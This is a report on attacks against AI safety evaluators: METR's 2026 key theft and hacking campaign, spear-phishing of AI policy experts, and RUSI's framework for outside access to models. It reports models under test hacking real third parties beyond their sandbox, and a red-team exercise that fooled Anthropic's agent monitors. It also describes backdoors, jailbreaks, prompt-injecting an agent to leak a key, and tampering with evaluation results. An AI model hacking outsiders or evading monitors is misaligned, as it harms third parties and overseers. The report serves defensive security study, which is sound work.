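# Espionage and Disinformation Against AI Safety Monitors, and How to Limit What Monitoring Systems Expose

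## What AI safety monitors do, what they hold and why they are attacked

An AI safety monitor is any body outside an AI developer that tests, audits, inspects or watches AI systems or the computers that run them. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also test their own models, but a company has commercial reasons to interpret its results favorably, and outsiders cannot see how it reached them. A monitor gives governments and the public a second opinion. To do so, it has to examine material that the developer hides from competitors and criminals, and that material can then also leak from the monitor.

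### The kinds of monitor

Most current monitors are evaluators, which test AI models, often before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do without human help. An agent is a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. Irregular is a company that runs cybersecurity tests for developers. It made the news in August 2026, when a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting a Meta model reach the internet, where the model broke into another company's systems (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

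Governments also run evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries and point out that AISI depends on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. AISI published tests of two OpenAI models that December, so it had not permanently lost all access, but a monitor that depends on goodwill could lose its access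 over one bad leak.

Legally required auditors are still rare. Most risk management in the industry is voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices mandatory.

International inspectorates for AI exist only as proposals. Under the more ambitious ones, inspectors or instruments would check whether data centres comply with treaty limits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear plants. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter international body with no power to compel anyone. It would watch for AI systems slipping out of human control, mainly through public traces such as network records, code repositories and users' transcripts. The paper estimates that the body would cost around $50 million for the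 first two to three years, and predicts that spies would treat it as a "high-value target" because of the data it would gather in one place.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on third-party assessment, puts the field's specialised workforce at probably a few hundred full-time people, working in a handful of nonprofits and government-backed institutes.

### What they hold

Login credentials are the simplest thing to steal. An evaluator usually reaches a model over the internet with an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who copies it use the model. METR (2026) sorts its holdings into four categories by sensitivity. Published material is the least sensitive, followed by keys and unpublished results for public models. The third category covers keys that give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and models' hidden chain of thought (the reasoning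 a model writes out before it answers, which developers often keep from customers). The most sensitive category is business secrets: how a company designs and trains its models, when it will release them, and what has gone wrong inside the company.

Access to a model without safeguards is valuable. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that evaluators need a "helpful only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that two OpenAI models with safeguards off took control of a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. The median run of the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured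 router gave the models a head start, so the result does not carry over directly to a well-guarded company. Criminals would still pay for such access, and stealing an evaluator's access key may be easier than breaking into the developer's own systems.

AI safety monitors now receive large amounts of confidential company information. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at four competing companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists some of what the companies also shared: how they use AI agents internally, what their monitoring systems look like, certain features of their models' architecture, and private reports of incidents in which agents had misbehaved. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors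 Anthropic's own agents. Acting as a hostile AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort, though METR adds that the software would have caught the attempt almost at once if it could also have read the researcher's notes. A detailed record of that exercise would show how to get past Anthropic's defences, and a thief who stole it from METR might also find material from the other three companies.

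Monitors obtain more information when they review company documents. METR says its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an Anthropic internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these assessors may receive source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

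Monitors also have secrets of their own, above all their unpublished tests. Before a model arrives, AISI designs its evaluations and writes down the method, the scoring rules and even the headline claims it expects to make. This keeps the testing careful when time is short, but it also means that a nearly complete test plan is stored on a server before testing starts. The institute asks developers for non-logging guarantees, which are promises not to record the questions its testers send. Schedules are sensitive too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes animal codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda", and warns staff against even confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since a few such denials would let a listener work out what it does have. It also lists meeting titles on the screen outside a conference room as a risk.

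The last asset is credibility, because findings change nothing without it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it model access and free usage. That arrangement leaves room for doubt, which critics have used. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could choose which employees some of the new assessors speak to and limit what those assessors see. A monitor can also damage its own credibility. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them took sustained action against real people.

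Monitors would be safer if they held less information, but those with little access can find few problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a survey of research aims, reports wide academic agreement that deeper access allows closer scrutiny. It also finds that the secure facilities auditors use lag behind what engineers could already build.

### Four aims of an attacker

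One reason to attack a monitor is to steal a developer's secrets through it. In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service wants a developer's training methods but cannot get past the company's security team. It sends a job application with a malware-infected CV to an evaluator with forty staff, and a month later it is reading notes a researcher took at the developer's office. Attackers may also want to use a model. Those who probed METR's systems in May 2026 seemed to be after money and perhaps frontier model access.

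An attacker may instead want to learn in advance what the monitor will check. Suppose a contractor copies an evaluator's three hundred test questions some weeks before a test, and the developer trains its model to refuse exactly those requests. The model would pass but still answer similar requests that were not in the test. In a treaty inspection, the attacker would want the list of data centres that inspectors plan to visit. This kind of theft exposes no trade secrets, and it is hard to detect afterwards because its only visible effect is a good result.

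An attacker can also change the finding itself. In a hypothetical example, a model fails 24 of 200 safety trials, a rate of 12%, and the agreed limit is 5%. An intruder with access to the results database changes 19 of the failures to passes. The recorded failure rate drops to 2.5%, and the evaluator approves the model in good faith. An alarm for large data transfers out of the network would not go off, because the intruder doesn't need to take any data out.

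The fourth aim is to discredit a finding or the person who made it, which may not require a break-in. For example, the night before an evaluator publishes a critical report, an anonymous account might post two hundred of the evaluator's emails, all genuine except one in which the director appears to promise a rival company a damaging result. Stealing documents and publishing them, sometimes with alterations, is known as hack-and-leak. The forged email is disinformation, which is false or doctored material spread to deceive. Mother Jones's complaint about OpenAI's assessors is not disinformation, and neither is an authentic leak. The distinction matters because a monitor that treated every critic as a hostile agent would become less trustworthy.

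Defending against one of these aims can make it harder to defend against another. If an evaluator deletes a developer's files on the day a test ends, there is less for a thief to steal later. But if a doctored version of one of those files then appears in the press, the evaluator no longer has the original to compare it with.

### Five ideas from computer security

*Attack surface* means all the points at which an outsider could get into a system, take data from it or change it. An organisation's attack surface usually extends beyond its own computers. For example, METR's *Privacy Notice* names one outside company that handles its newsletter and another that handles job applications. A break-in at either could expose information about people who deal with METR.

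*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. At METR, for example, only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see what that model writes. An attacker who takes over a colleague's account can reach only that colleague's projects. Least privilege also slows work, since people have to request access to things they could once open without asking.

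An *air gap* means that a computer has no network connection to the outside. An evaluator might read a developer's source code on a machine in a locked room with no network cable or wireless card. People still have to carry files in and out, so an infected memory stick can cross the gap. Some tests also make little sense on an isolated machine. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. An air gap would have kept the agents away from real people but made the test less realistic.

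A *hash commitment* lets someone fix a record now and reveal it later. A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 256 bits. Call the record *m*, and let *r* be a long random number that the monitor keeps secret for the time being. The monitor computes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", and publishes *c*. Later it publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare. Changing a single letter of *m* gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that produces the same *c*. The random number matters when the record is easy to guess: if *m* were only the word "pass" or "fail", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched. As an example, an evaluator could publish the fingerprint of its test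 questions in March and the questions themselves in June, which would prove that it did not swap them once it had seen the results. The method gives no protection against a record that was false when the monitor made the commitment.

A *digital signature* ties a document to whoever holds a particular private key. The signer uses the key to compute a number from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits. If a journalist receives a report attributed to an evaluator and the signature does not verify, either someone has altered the text or the evaluator never signed it. Signatures help most with documents that an organisation always signs. They do little for a leaked chat message, which nobody would expect to be signed. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign forgeries that pass the signature check.

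### Why older inspectorates supply much of the evidence

The public record of attacks on AI monitors is short and recent, with nothing yet comparable to what is known about attacks on nuclear, chemical-weapons and anti-doping inspectors. These inspectors have worked for decades in much the same position as AI monitors. A host lets them see some of its secrets, while others want to read their files or ruin their reputations. Some of their opponents were governments with professional spies, and court cases, official inquiries and former inspectors have since made public much of what happened. Anyone who wants to know how a determined state attacks a monitor therefore has to start with these older cases, although the comparison is weaker in at least two respects.

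A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training, has the whole model, whereas a spy who reads a nuclear inspector's notebook still has to build the centrifuge plant and find the uranium. The thief can run the model on any large enough set of suitable computers and train its safeguards out. The theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. A monitor's exposure to this risk depends on its level of access. If an evaluator holds only an API key, someone who steals the key can use the model until the developer cancels it. An assessor who works with checkpoints handles the weights, which helps to explain why OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols.

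The other difference is that AI evaluators have much less legal protection than weapons inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspection team's papers the same inviolability as a diplomat's, and the IAEA has privileges and immunities under international agreements. METR and Apollo Research are small private bodies with nothing similar. A court can order them to produce documents, a border officer can search a researcher's laptop, and a company that dislikes a finding can sue. AISI is better placed because it is part of a government and has help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but that does not give its staff diplomatic status when they travel. Immunity mostly protects against pressure that a host government can apply openly, through police, courts and customs officers. It does not stop hackers, and spies have not always respected it.

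## The 2026 break-ins at METR

On 31 August 2026 METR published an account of two attacks on its systems. In March someone stole one of its API keys and used it for three weeks. In May a group of hackers searched its websites and accounts for a way in and, as far as METR can tell, did not find one. METR calls both incidents near-misses, although the March theft succeeded.

METR sorts its secrets into four categories, which affected how much an intruder could take. The two middle categories, one for public models and one for unreleased or unguarded models, each contain both data and credentials. A transcript of a public model's test therefore has the same rating as a key for using that model, even though a thief can do more with the key. METR strictly limits access to the two most sensitive categories and lets researchers handle the rest with little friction. In borderline cases, METR treats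 a public model as less sensitive even if the developer has agreed not to retain METR's queries, but treats a model as sensitive if its safeguards are off or a government restricts its use.

### March: a stolen key

The March theft began with a researcher who had no access to the two sensitive categories. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had deliberately made it reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server held a key to METR's general account for public models. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the application, meaning an AI wrote most of it from plain-language requests.

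The researcher's application had a flaw in its login check, and for several days anyone on the internet could use it. The check had failed open, meaning that it let everybody in. An owner sees nothing unusual when this happens because the page still loads, whereas a check that fails closed locks everyone out, including the owner, who soon notices.

METR suspects that the thief found the server through certificate transparency logs, which are public lists of the security certificates that websites obtain so that browsers will trust them. A new site's name usually appears there almost at once. Searching these lists for names that suggest language models or agents turns up hastily built sites, some of which hold a key. If METR is right, the thief was looking for any usable key and came across METR by chance.

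The intruder got the key simply by telling one of the researcher's agents to reveal it. They also added their own login credential to the server so they could return later. Over the next three weeks, they used the key to run public models, at a market price of about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is a commercial value and not a direct financial loss, as Infosecurity Magazine points out. METR did not say what the intruder used the models for.

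METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. First, its evaluations use models so heavily that a large jump in traffic did not stand out, and its staff were used to odd error messages, including false warnings that an account had sent too many requests. Second, the internal usage dashboard did not show every user the data on requests refused for that reason. Third, METR was not paying for the usage, so no budget ran out and it did not get the invoice an ordinary customer would have received, and the developer's system offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

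Once METR's staff realised that the extra traffic did not belong to any evaluation, they traced it to the personal server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, shut down the server, kept a copy of its disk for investigation and replaced every credential stored on the server. They also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Calif, a security firm that consults for METR, checked the findings and did its own assessment. METR's own search found no intrusion beyond the one key.

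### May: a campaign against METR and an open database

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They relied heavily on AI agents to find weaknesses. They tried username and password pairs leaked from other websites (credential stuffing) and tried to obtain access tokens from login services. They also scanned new services as METR put them online and sent METR's staff phishing messages, which imitate a trusted sender to steal a login.

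METR responded by switching off nearly all its public services. It also cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. That precaution is disruptive for an evaluator, because work on an unreleased model stops when nobody can open the results.

At about the same time, METR's website had a security flaw. The site has a viewer where the public can read transcripts of model tests, and the viewer used an interface that accepted database queries. By default these queries reached only public data, but a bug made it possible to read unpublished evaluation data as well. At worst this should have exposed results on public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model data in the database.

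An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took the interface offline and paid the researcher a reward. METR's records showed that the hackers had probed the same interface in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find and exploit the bug, pick out the right files and download them, all without causing an error message.

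This argument is sensible, but it is probabilistic and depends on how good the records were. METR has since widened its logging of database queries, which suggests that it wanted fuller records than it had. It also admits in a footnote that it took the flawed interface down in the first days of the emergency, then put it back online after its emergency review missed the bug. Fortunately for METR, the hackers did not try the interface again.

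If the hackers had found the bug, they could have copied test results but not changed a fail to a pass, because the interface was read-only. METR describes the exposed material as model output, so it would not have given them a key to a frontier model. They might still have learned how an unreleased model behaves, which would interest its developer's competitors.

### What held, what failed and what METR changed

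Least privilege limited the damage in March. The researcher could not reach sensitive models, so the thief, despite having complete control of the server, obtained only a key to products that anyone can buy. If a colleague who tested unreleased models had built the same application with their own key, the thief could have spent three weeks using a model without safeguards. METR believes that nobody accessed companies' business secrets in either incident.

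A researcher had copied a key to a personal server, where METR's controls could do little about it. METR has since expanded its rules on keeping credentials and data on outside devices, and researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the internet. METR has also added spending alerts to its keys where it can and tried to eliminate false alarms.

Two other boundaries failed in May. The first, between public and unpublished data, depended only on a default setting in one program, and the bug made it possible to bypass that setting. The second, between sensitive and less sensitive data, failed because a person or program had put sensitive records in a database with looser rules, so the strict rules for sensitive data did not protect them.

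METR's most important reform, which addresses the first of these two failures, was to run its public applications in an environment isolated from its internal systems. In this kind of arrangement, staff copy the transcripts they want to publish into the public environment, and the viewer can search only those copies. An attacker who finds a bug in the viewer can then read the whole public database but cannot reach the internal one from there. Staff have to maintain a second set of systems and take an extra step before each publication. Isolation also does not prevent filing errors, and a sensitive transcript that someone copies across by mistake is still exposed.

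The other changes are more routine. METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from Calif, including further simulated attacks. It shut down systems it no longer needed, which reduced its attack surface, made its credentials expire sooner and began to watch for unusual use of its keys. Before these changes, METR's controls had helped it obtain a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor judges whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II audit also tests whether they work over a period of months.

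Nearly everything known about the two incidents comes from METR itself. Several of the AI companies it works with read its account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes after their comments. Press reports such as ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* retell that account and add no independent evidence. Calif is an outside firm, but METR chose and hired it. METR recommends a stricter standard for AI companies. When their agents cause serious incidents, it wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In METR's favour, it volunteered embarrassing details, such as having put the flawed interface back online.

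Neither incident is evidence of state espionage. The March thief used the key to run public models, and METR's information suggested that the May group wanted money. METR has not said who warned it or how that person knew, so the May group's motive is less certain than its methods, which METR observed directly.

### When a test environment endangers other people

An evaluator's systems can also endanger outsiders. At the end of July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test in Irregular's environment had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case in early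 August. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Meta and Google also disclosed cases, which Irregular attributes to the same issue. The UK institute, AISI, had instead given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs, and says that its investigation found no resulting harm. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

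These evaluators had much the same difficulty noticing trouble as METR in March. In a cyber test the model is supposed to attack something, so ordinary alarms go off all the time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports real incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At AISI the behaviour began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when general network monitoring picked up an unusual data transfer. Staff contained the behaviour within about an hour. AISI has since begun monitoring each evaluation as it runs and tightened limits on internet access, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. Semafor reports that Irregular cut off internet access completely for the models it tests, which makes the tests safer but less realistic.

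Irregular also faced criticism for how little it disclosed. In August it would not say whether other clients had had the same problem, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Irregular later traced the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. A critic quoted by The Record complained that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Both Anthropic and AISI turned to METR for an outside review. Anthropic proposed giving METR all the transcripts and some access to the models involved. Such reviews make the disclosures easier to check, but they add to the sensitive material METR has to protect.

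### Spies and AI policy researchers

There is better evidence of state interest in people who study and advise on AI policy. On 1 October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a campaign by a group it calls TA419 and considers Chinese. Since at least April 2025, the group had been trying to steal logins from think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors, mainly in the United States and Japan. Its recent targets included experts on AI regulation and export controls.

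The hackers posed as people their targets might know. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that in July 2026 they impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In another case they posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* dates that approach to February 2026.

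The first email was harmless, such as an invitation to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee". If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to a fake Microsoft login window. The hackers' server passed whatever the victim typed to the real Microsoft site and captured the password and the session cookie, a small file that a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. One-time codes sent to a phone do not stop this attack, because the server passes them on while they are still valid. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which replace the typed password with a cryptographic key that works only at the real website's address.

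Fewer than ten people, at a handful of organisations, received these messages. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story, identifies one of them as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the message from "Parker" seemed slightly odd, asked others in the field and discovered the fraud. RBC-Ukraine says analysts have not confirmed any successful break-in but warn that the campaign may be larger than they have seen.

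Proofpoint bases its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which fits the priorities of Chinese intelligence. The choice of targets alone is weak evidence, since other governments also want to know what the US government plans to do about AI. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. Proofpoint concludes that the group was interested in American policymaking as well as in stealing technology.

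An earlier campaign targeted people closer to the technology. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) describes how a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. The sender posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool and claimed that the attached file contained the details.

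Proofpoint has not published a list of TA419's targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether any evaluator was among them. The same approach would be well suited to targeting an evaluator, because its staff regularly receive real requests from Anthropic employees to comment on confidential material.

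## RUSI's framework for giving outside testers access

METR tightened its own rules after the break-ins, but AI developers and evaluators have no common standard for what outsiders may see or how they should protect it. Each developer agrees its own terms with each evaluator. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, proposed a shared framework. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the kinds of access an evaluator might want, rates the security risks of each and suggests ways to reduce them.

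RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted individual specialists, hearing from 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies, evaluators, cybersecurity and government. Google, a developer with a possible interest in limiting outsiders' access, supported the project. The first recommendation in RUSI's online summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

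The framework covers testing of closed models, whose weights developers keep private, by private evaluators or independent researchers. It leaves out open models and access by government regulators or law enforcement. It deals mainly with human attackers and human error, and largely sets aside misbehavior by the model itself. The incidents in Irregular's test environment therefore fit the framework only partly, because they began with a human error but nobody had told the models to attack real companies.

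### Three levels of access

Hurel and colleagues borrow their access levels from the proposal in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator can prompt the model and read its answers, but sees nothing of its inner workings and receives only basic documentation.

AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word it could have written next. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples the evaluator chooses. The developer provides more detailed documents about training and safety measures.

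AL3, or white-box access, gives the evaluator access to everything, including the weights, architecture and training data. The evaluator can study activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt, and gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The developer also shares its internal test findings and design documents.

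The two papers define the access levels slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues put a model's raw chain of thought in AL1, along with versions of the model that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, while Hurel and colleagues put the raw chain of thought in AL2. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore provide quite different access depending on which paper's definition it used. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as part of access and set a minimum of 20 business days even for AL1.

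### Seven risks

The framework sorts what can go wrong into seven categories:

- *Model theft* means that someone obtains a working copy of the model. They may take the weights, or they may use distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of the original's answers.
- *Capability reconstruction* means that someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
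- *Model manipulation* is a lasting change to the model itself, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Everyone who uses the model afterwards gets the altered version.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass* means tricking an unchanged model into ignoring its safety controls. The effect of a jailbreak ends with the session.
- *Accidental exposure* covers leaks that nobody intended.
- *Credential compromise* is the theft or misuse of an evaluator's login or key.
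- *Access persistence* means that an evaluator's access still works after the agreed period, and an attacker takes advantage of it.

These can lead to weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, which has its own column in the ratings. For instance, an attacker might use a jailbroken model to write ransomware.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats in their categories are hypothetical and that their real examples do not necessarily involve evaluators. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They classify this as accidental exposure, which describes Meta's role better than the uploader's.

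### Three rows of the matrix

The centre of the paper is the Access–Risk Matrix, a grid with eight types of access down the side and the risks across the top. A rating of high means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps noticeably, and low that it helps only indirectly or a little. The authors call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. Three of the eight types of access look like this, with a dash where the authors saw no applicable risk:

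| Risk | Querying the model | Changing its internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | – | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | High |
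| Access persistence | Medium | High | High |

Querying a model is among the least risky types of access overall, but it has a high rating for jailbreaks. This is its only high rating, and it reflects that an attacker needs to send the model prompts to trick it. Theft gets a medium rating because of distillation. The dash is there because nobody can alter a model just by asking it questions.

These ratings do not measure the damage an attack would do or account for what an attacker could do without the evaluator. Once a model is on sale, any customer can try to jailbreak it, so an evaluator with the same access as a customer adds almost nothing to that risk. An evaluator who can query an unreleased model with its safeguards off adds a great deal, but both evaluators are in the same row.

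RUSI's framework rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access. Someone who can write to the weights can plant a backdoor, remove safety training or steal a version that never refuses. But the row covers both AL2 and AL3, which hides a large difference. An evaluator who fine-tunes a private copy on the developer's servers affects no other user, provided the developer deletes the copy afterwards, whereas an intruder who can edit the version that customers use affects all of them. A high rating for manipulation suits the second case much better. Charnock and colleagues, who count fine-tuning as part of AL2, think that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that developers could offer it today.

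Access to computing infrastructure covers the servers, networks and hardware that run the model. An attacker with this access might measure side channels (unintended signals such as timing or power use) to work out the model's secrets, tamper with the software that delivers its answers, or hijack the machines to run the model for their own purposes. The two high ratings concern logins. Credentials for these systems are valuable targets, and RUSI considers this the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

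### Stolen logins and forgotten accounts

Credential compromise and access persistence make other attacks easier, whatever kind of access the evaluator has. A thief who steals a query-only key can send prompts, and one who steals an administrator's server login may be able to change how the model runs.

An account left open after a test ends gives an attacker more time, and probably nobody is watching it. If a developer lets an evaluator send 50,000 prompts per working day, a 20-day test allows at most a million. If the account stays open for a year, or 250 working days, an intruder could collect 12.5 million answers, which would be far more useful for distillation. The thief who took METR's key had access for three weeks, and a key that expired after a few days would have ended that access sooner.

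Hurel and colleagues conclude that credential compromise and persistence amplify threats across every type of access, but their grid doesn't rate both problems for every type. It has no rating for credential compromise in the row on tools and software connected to the model, although another table in the paper lists that risk for them. It has none for persistence in the rows on reading a model's internals, training data or evaluation results. The conclusion is still sound for credentials, since people need some kind of login to reach any of these things remotely. The missing persistence ratings make some sense, because a thief who copied the weights on the first day gains little from another month of access unless the developer later stores a newer model in the same place.

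### Matching controls to a test

The paper's suggested controls are technical, procedural or contractual. Technical controls, such as keys that expire automatically, are part of the computer systems. Procedural controls are things people do, such as vetting staff or reviewing logs. Contractual controls are legally binding duties, such as destroying data or reporting a breach.

RUSI makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls and splits most of the others between the developer and the evaluator. It makes the evaluator solely responsible for none, which is odd given that METR's key was stolen from a researcher's own server. The list of controls also has no entry for model manipulation, although that risk is why RUSI gives changes to a model's internals a high rating. Sandboxed fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains a copy of the model in an isolated environment, is listed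 under jailbreaks and would cover part of the gap.

The controls could fit different jobs. In a hypothetical example, one team wants to check whether a new model refuses 2,000 dangerous requests, and another has to read the model's weights to look for a backdoor.

| | Test of refusals | Audit of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | AL1: prompts and final answers, up to 10,000 requests | AL3: weights and activations, read-only |
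| Expiry | Key stops working after 20 business days | Account lasts 30 business days, and a manager must renew it weekly |
| Logging | Developer records the account, time and number of requests, but not their text | Developer records every command and every file opened |
| Place of work | Evaluator's own office, on a managed laptop with a hardware security key | Room at the developer's site, on a machine with no internet connection |

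In the refusal test, the cap on requests lets the researcher ask each question five times but makes large-scale distillation impractical. The expiry date prevents access from continuing after it is needed. A hardware security key, a small device the researcher plugs in when logging in, protects against stolen credentials because a phishing email cannot copy it. If someone does get in, the record of request times may show activity at unusual hours, such as three in the morning.

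Logging can itself expose secrets. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns of queries, but storing the full text of those queries would give the developer the evaluator's test questions, which AISI's non-logging guarantees are meant to prevent. Recording only the account, time and volume is a compromise, but it will miss an intruder who sends a normal number of harmful requests during office hours.

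The weights audit needs stricter rules because copying the weights once is enough to steal them. Read-only access prevents manipulation, and the isolated machine makes theft and accidental exposure less likely. Access must be renewed weekly, so a forgotten account expires within days. The developer logs everything in this audit, so it will learn how the evaluator searches for backdoors. The evaluator may accept this in exchange for seeing the weights, but should expect the same search to work less well next time if the developer is dishonest.

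For audits that cannot take place on site, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests isolating the network and limiting its speed, among other measures. If the weights fill one terabyte and the outgoing connection carries ten kilobytes per second, copying them would take about three years, while sending a five-megabyte report would take under nine minutes. Such a limit is inexpensive, but it does not protect small secrets, such as a page describing how the developer filters its training data.

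Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An isolated room cannot stop a person from remembering a clever training method, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and on the evaluator keeping separate teams for competing clients.

The two jobs need different rules. Making the refusal team travel to the developer's site and work under full logging would slow the test and show the developer the questions. If the auditors could open the weights from a laptop at home, a single infected email attachment might let an attacker steal the model.

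### Would restricted testers miss dangers?

Every restriction on an evaluator also limits what the evaluator can find, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues. In Hurel and colleagues' summary of the paper, testers who can only send prompts can try only a limited number, and their choice of prompts biases the result. These testers may also misread why the model gave a particular answer, since they know little about how it works.

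Backdoors are hard to find with random prompts. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a certain phrase appears, and one prompt in a billion contains that phrase. An evaluator who sends a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. With access to gradients, the evaluator can instead search for inputs to which the model is suspiciously sensitive.

Log-probabilities help testers detect rare answers. If a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question with a probability of one in a thousand, a tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester with log-probabilities can see that probability after asking once. But sharing log-probabilities can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to work out details of a commercial model's architecture.

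In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found that access still fell well short of what such work requires. Evaluators could usually only send prompts and read answers, and some had only about a week with a model. Short tests tend to find only obvious problems because they leave no time to design new methods or repeat a failed run. More access can also correct overestimates of how dangerous a model is.

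Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models, which researchers can download and use as they like. Methods that work on the internals of these models have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompts alone missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI's agreement of November 2026 with four assessors may change that. It is reasonable to believe that restricted tests of closed models miss dangers, but nobody can say how many until someone publishes results.

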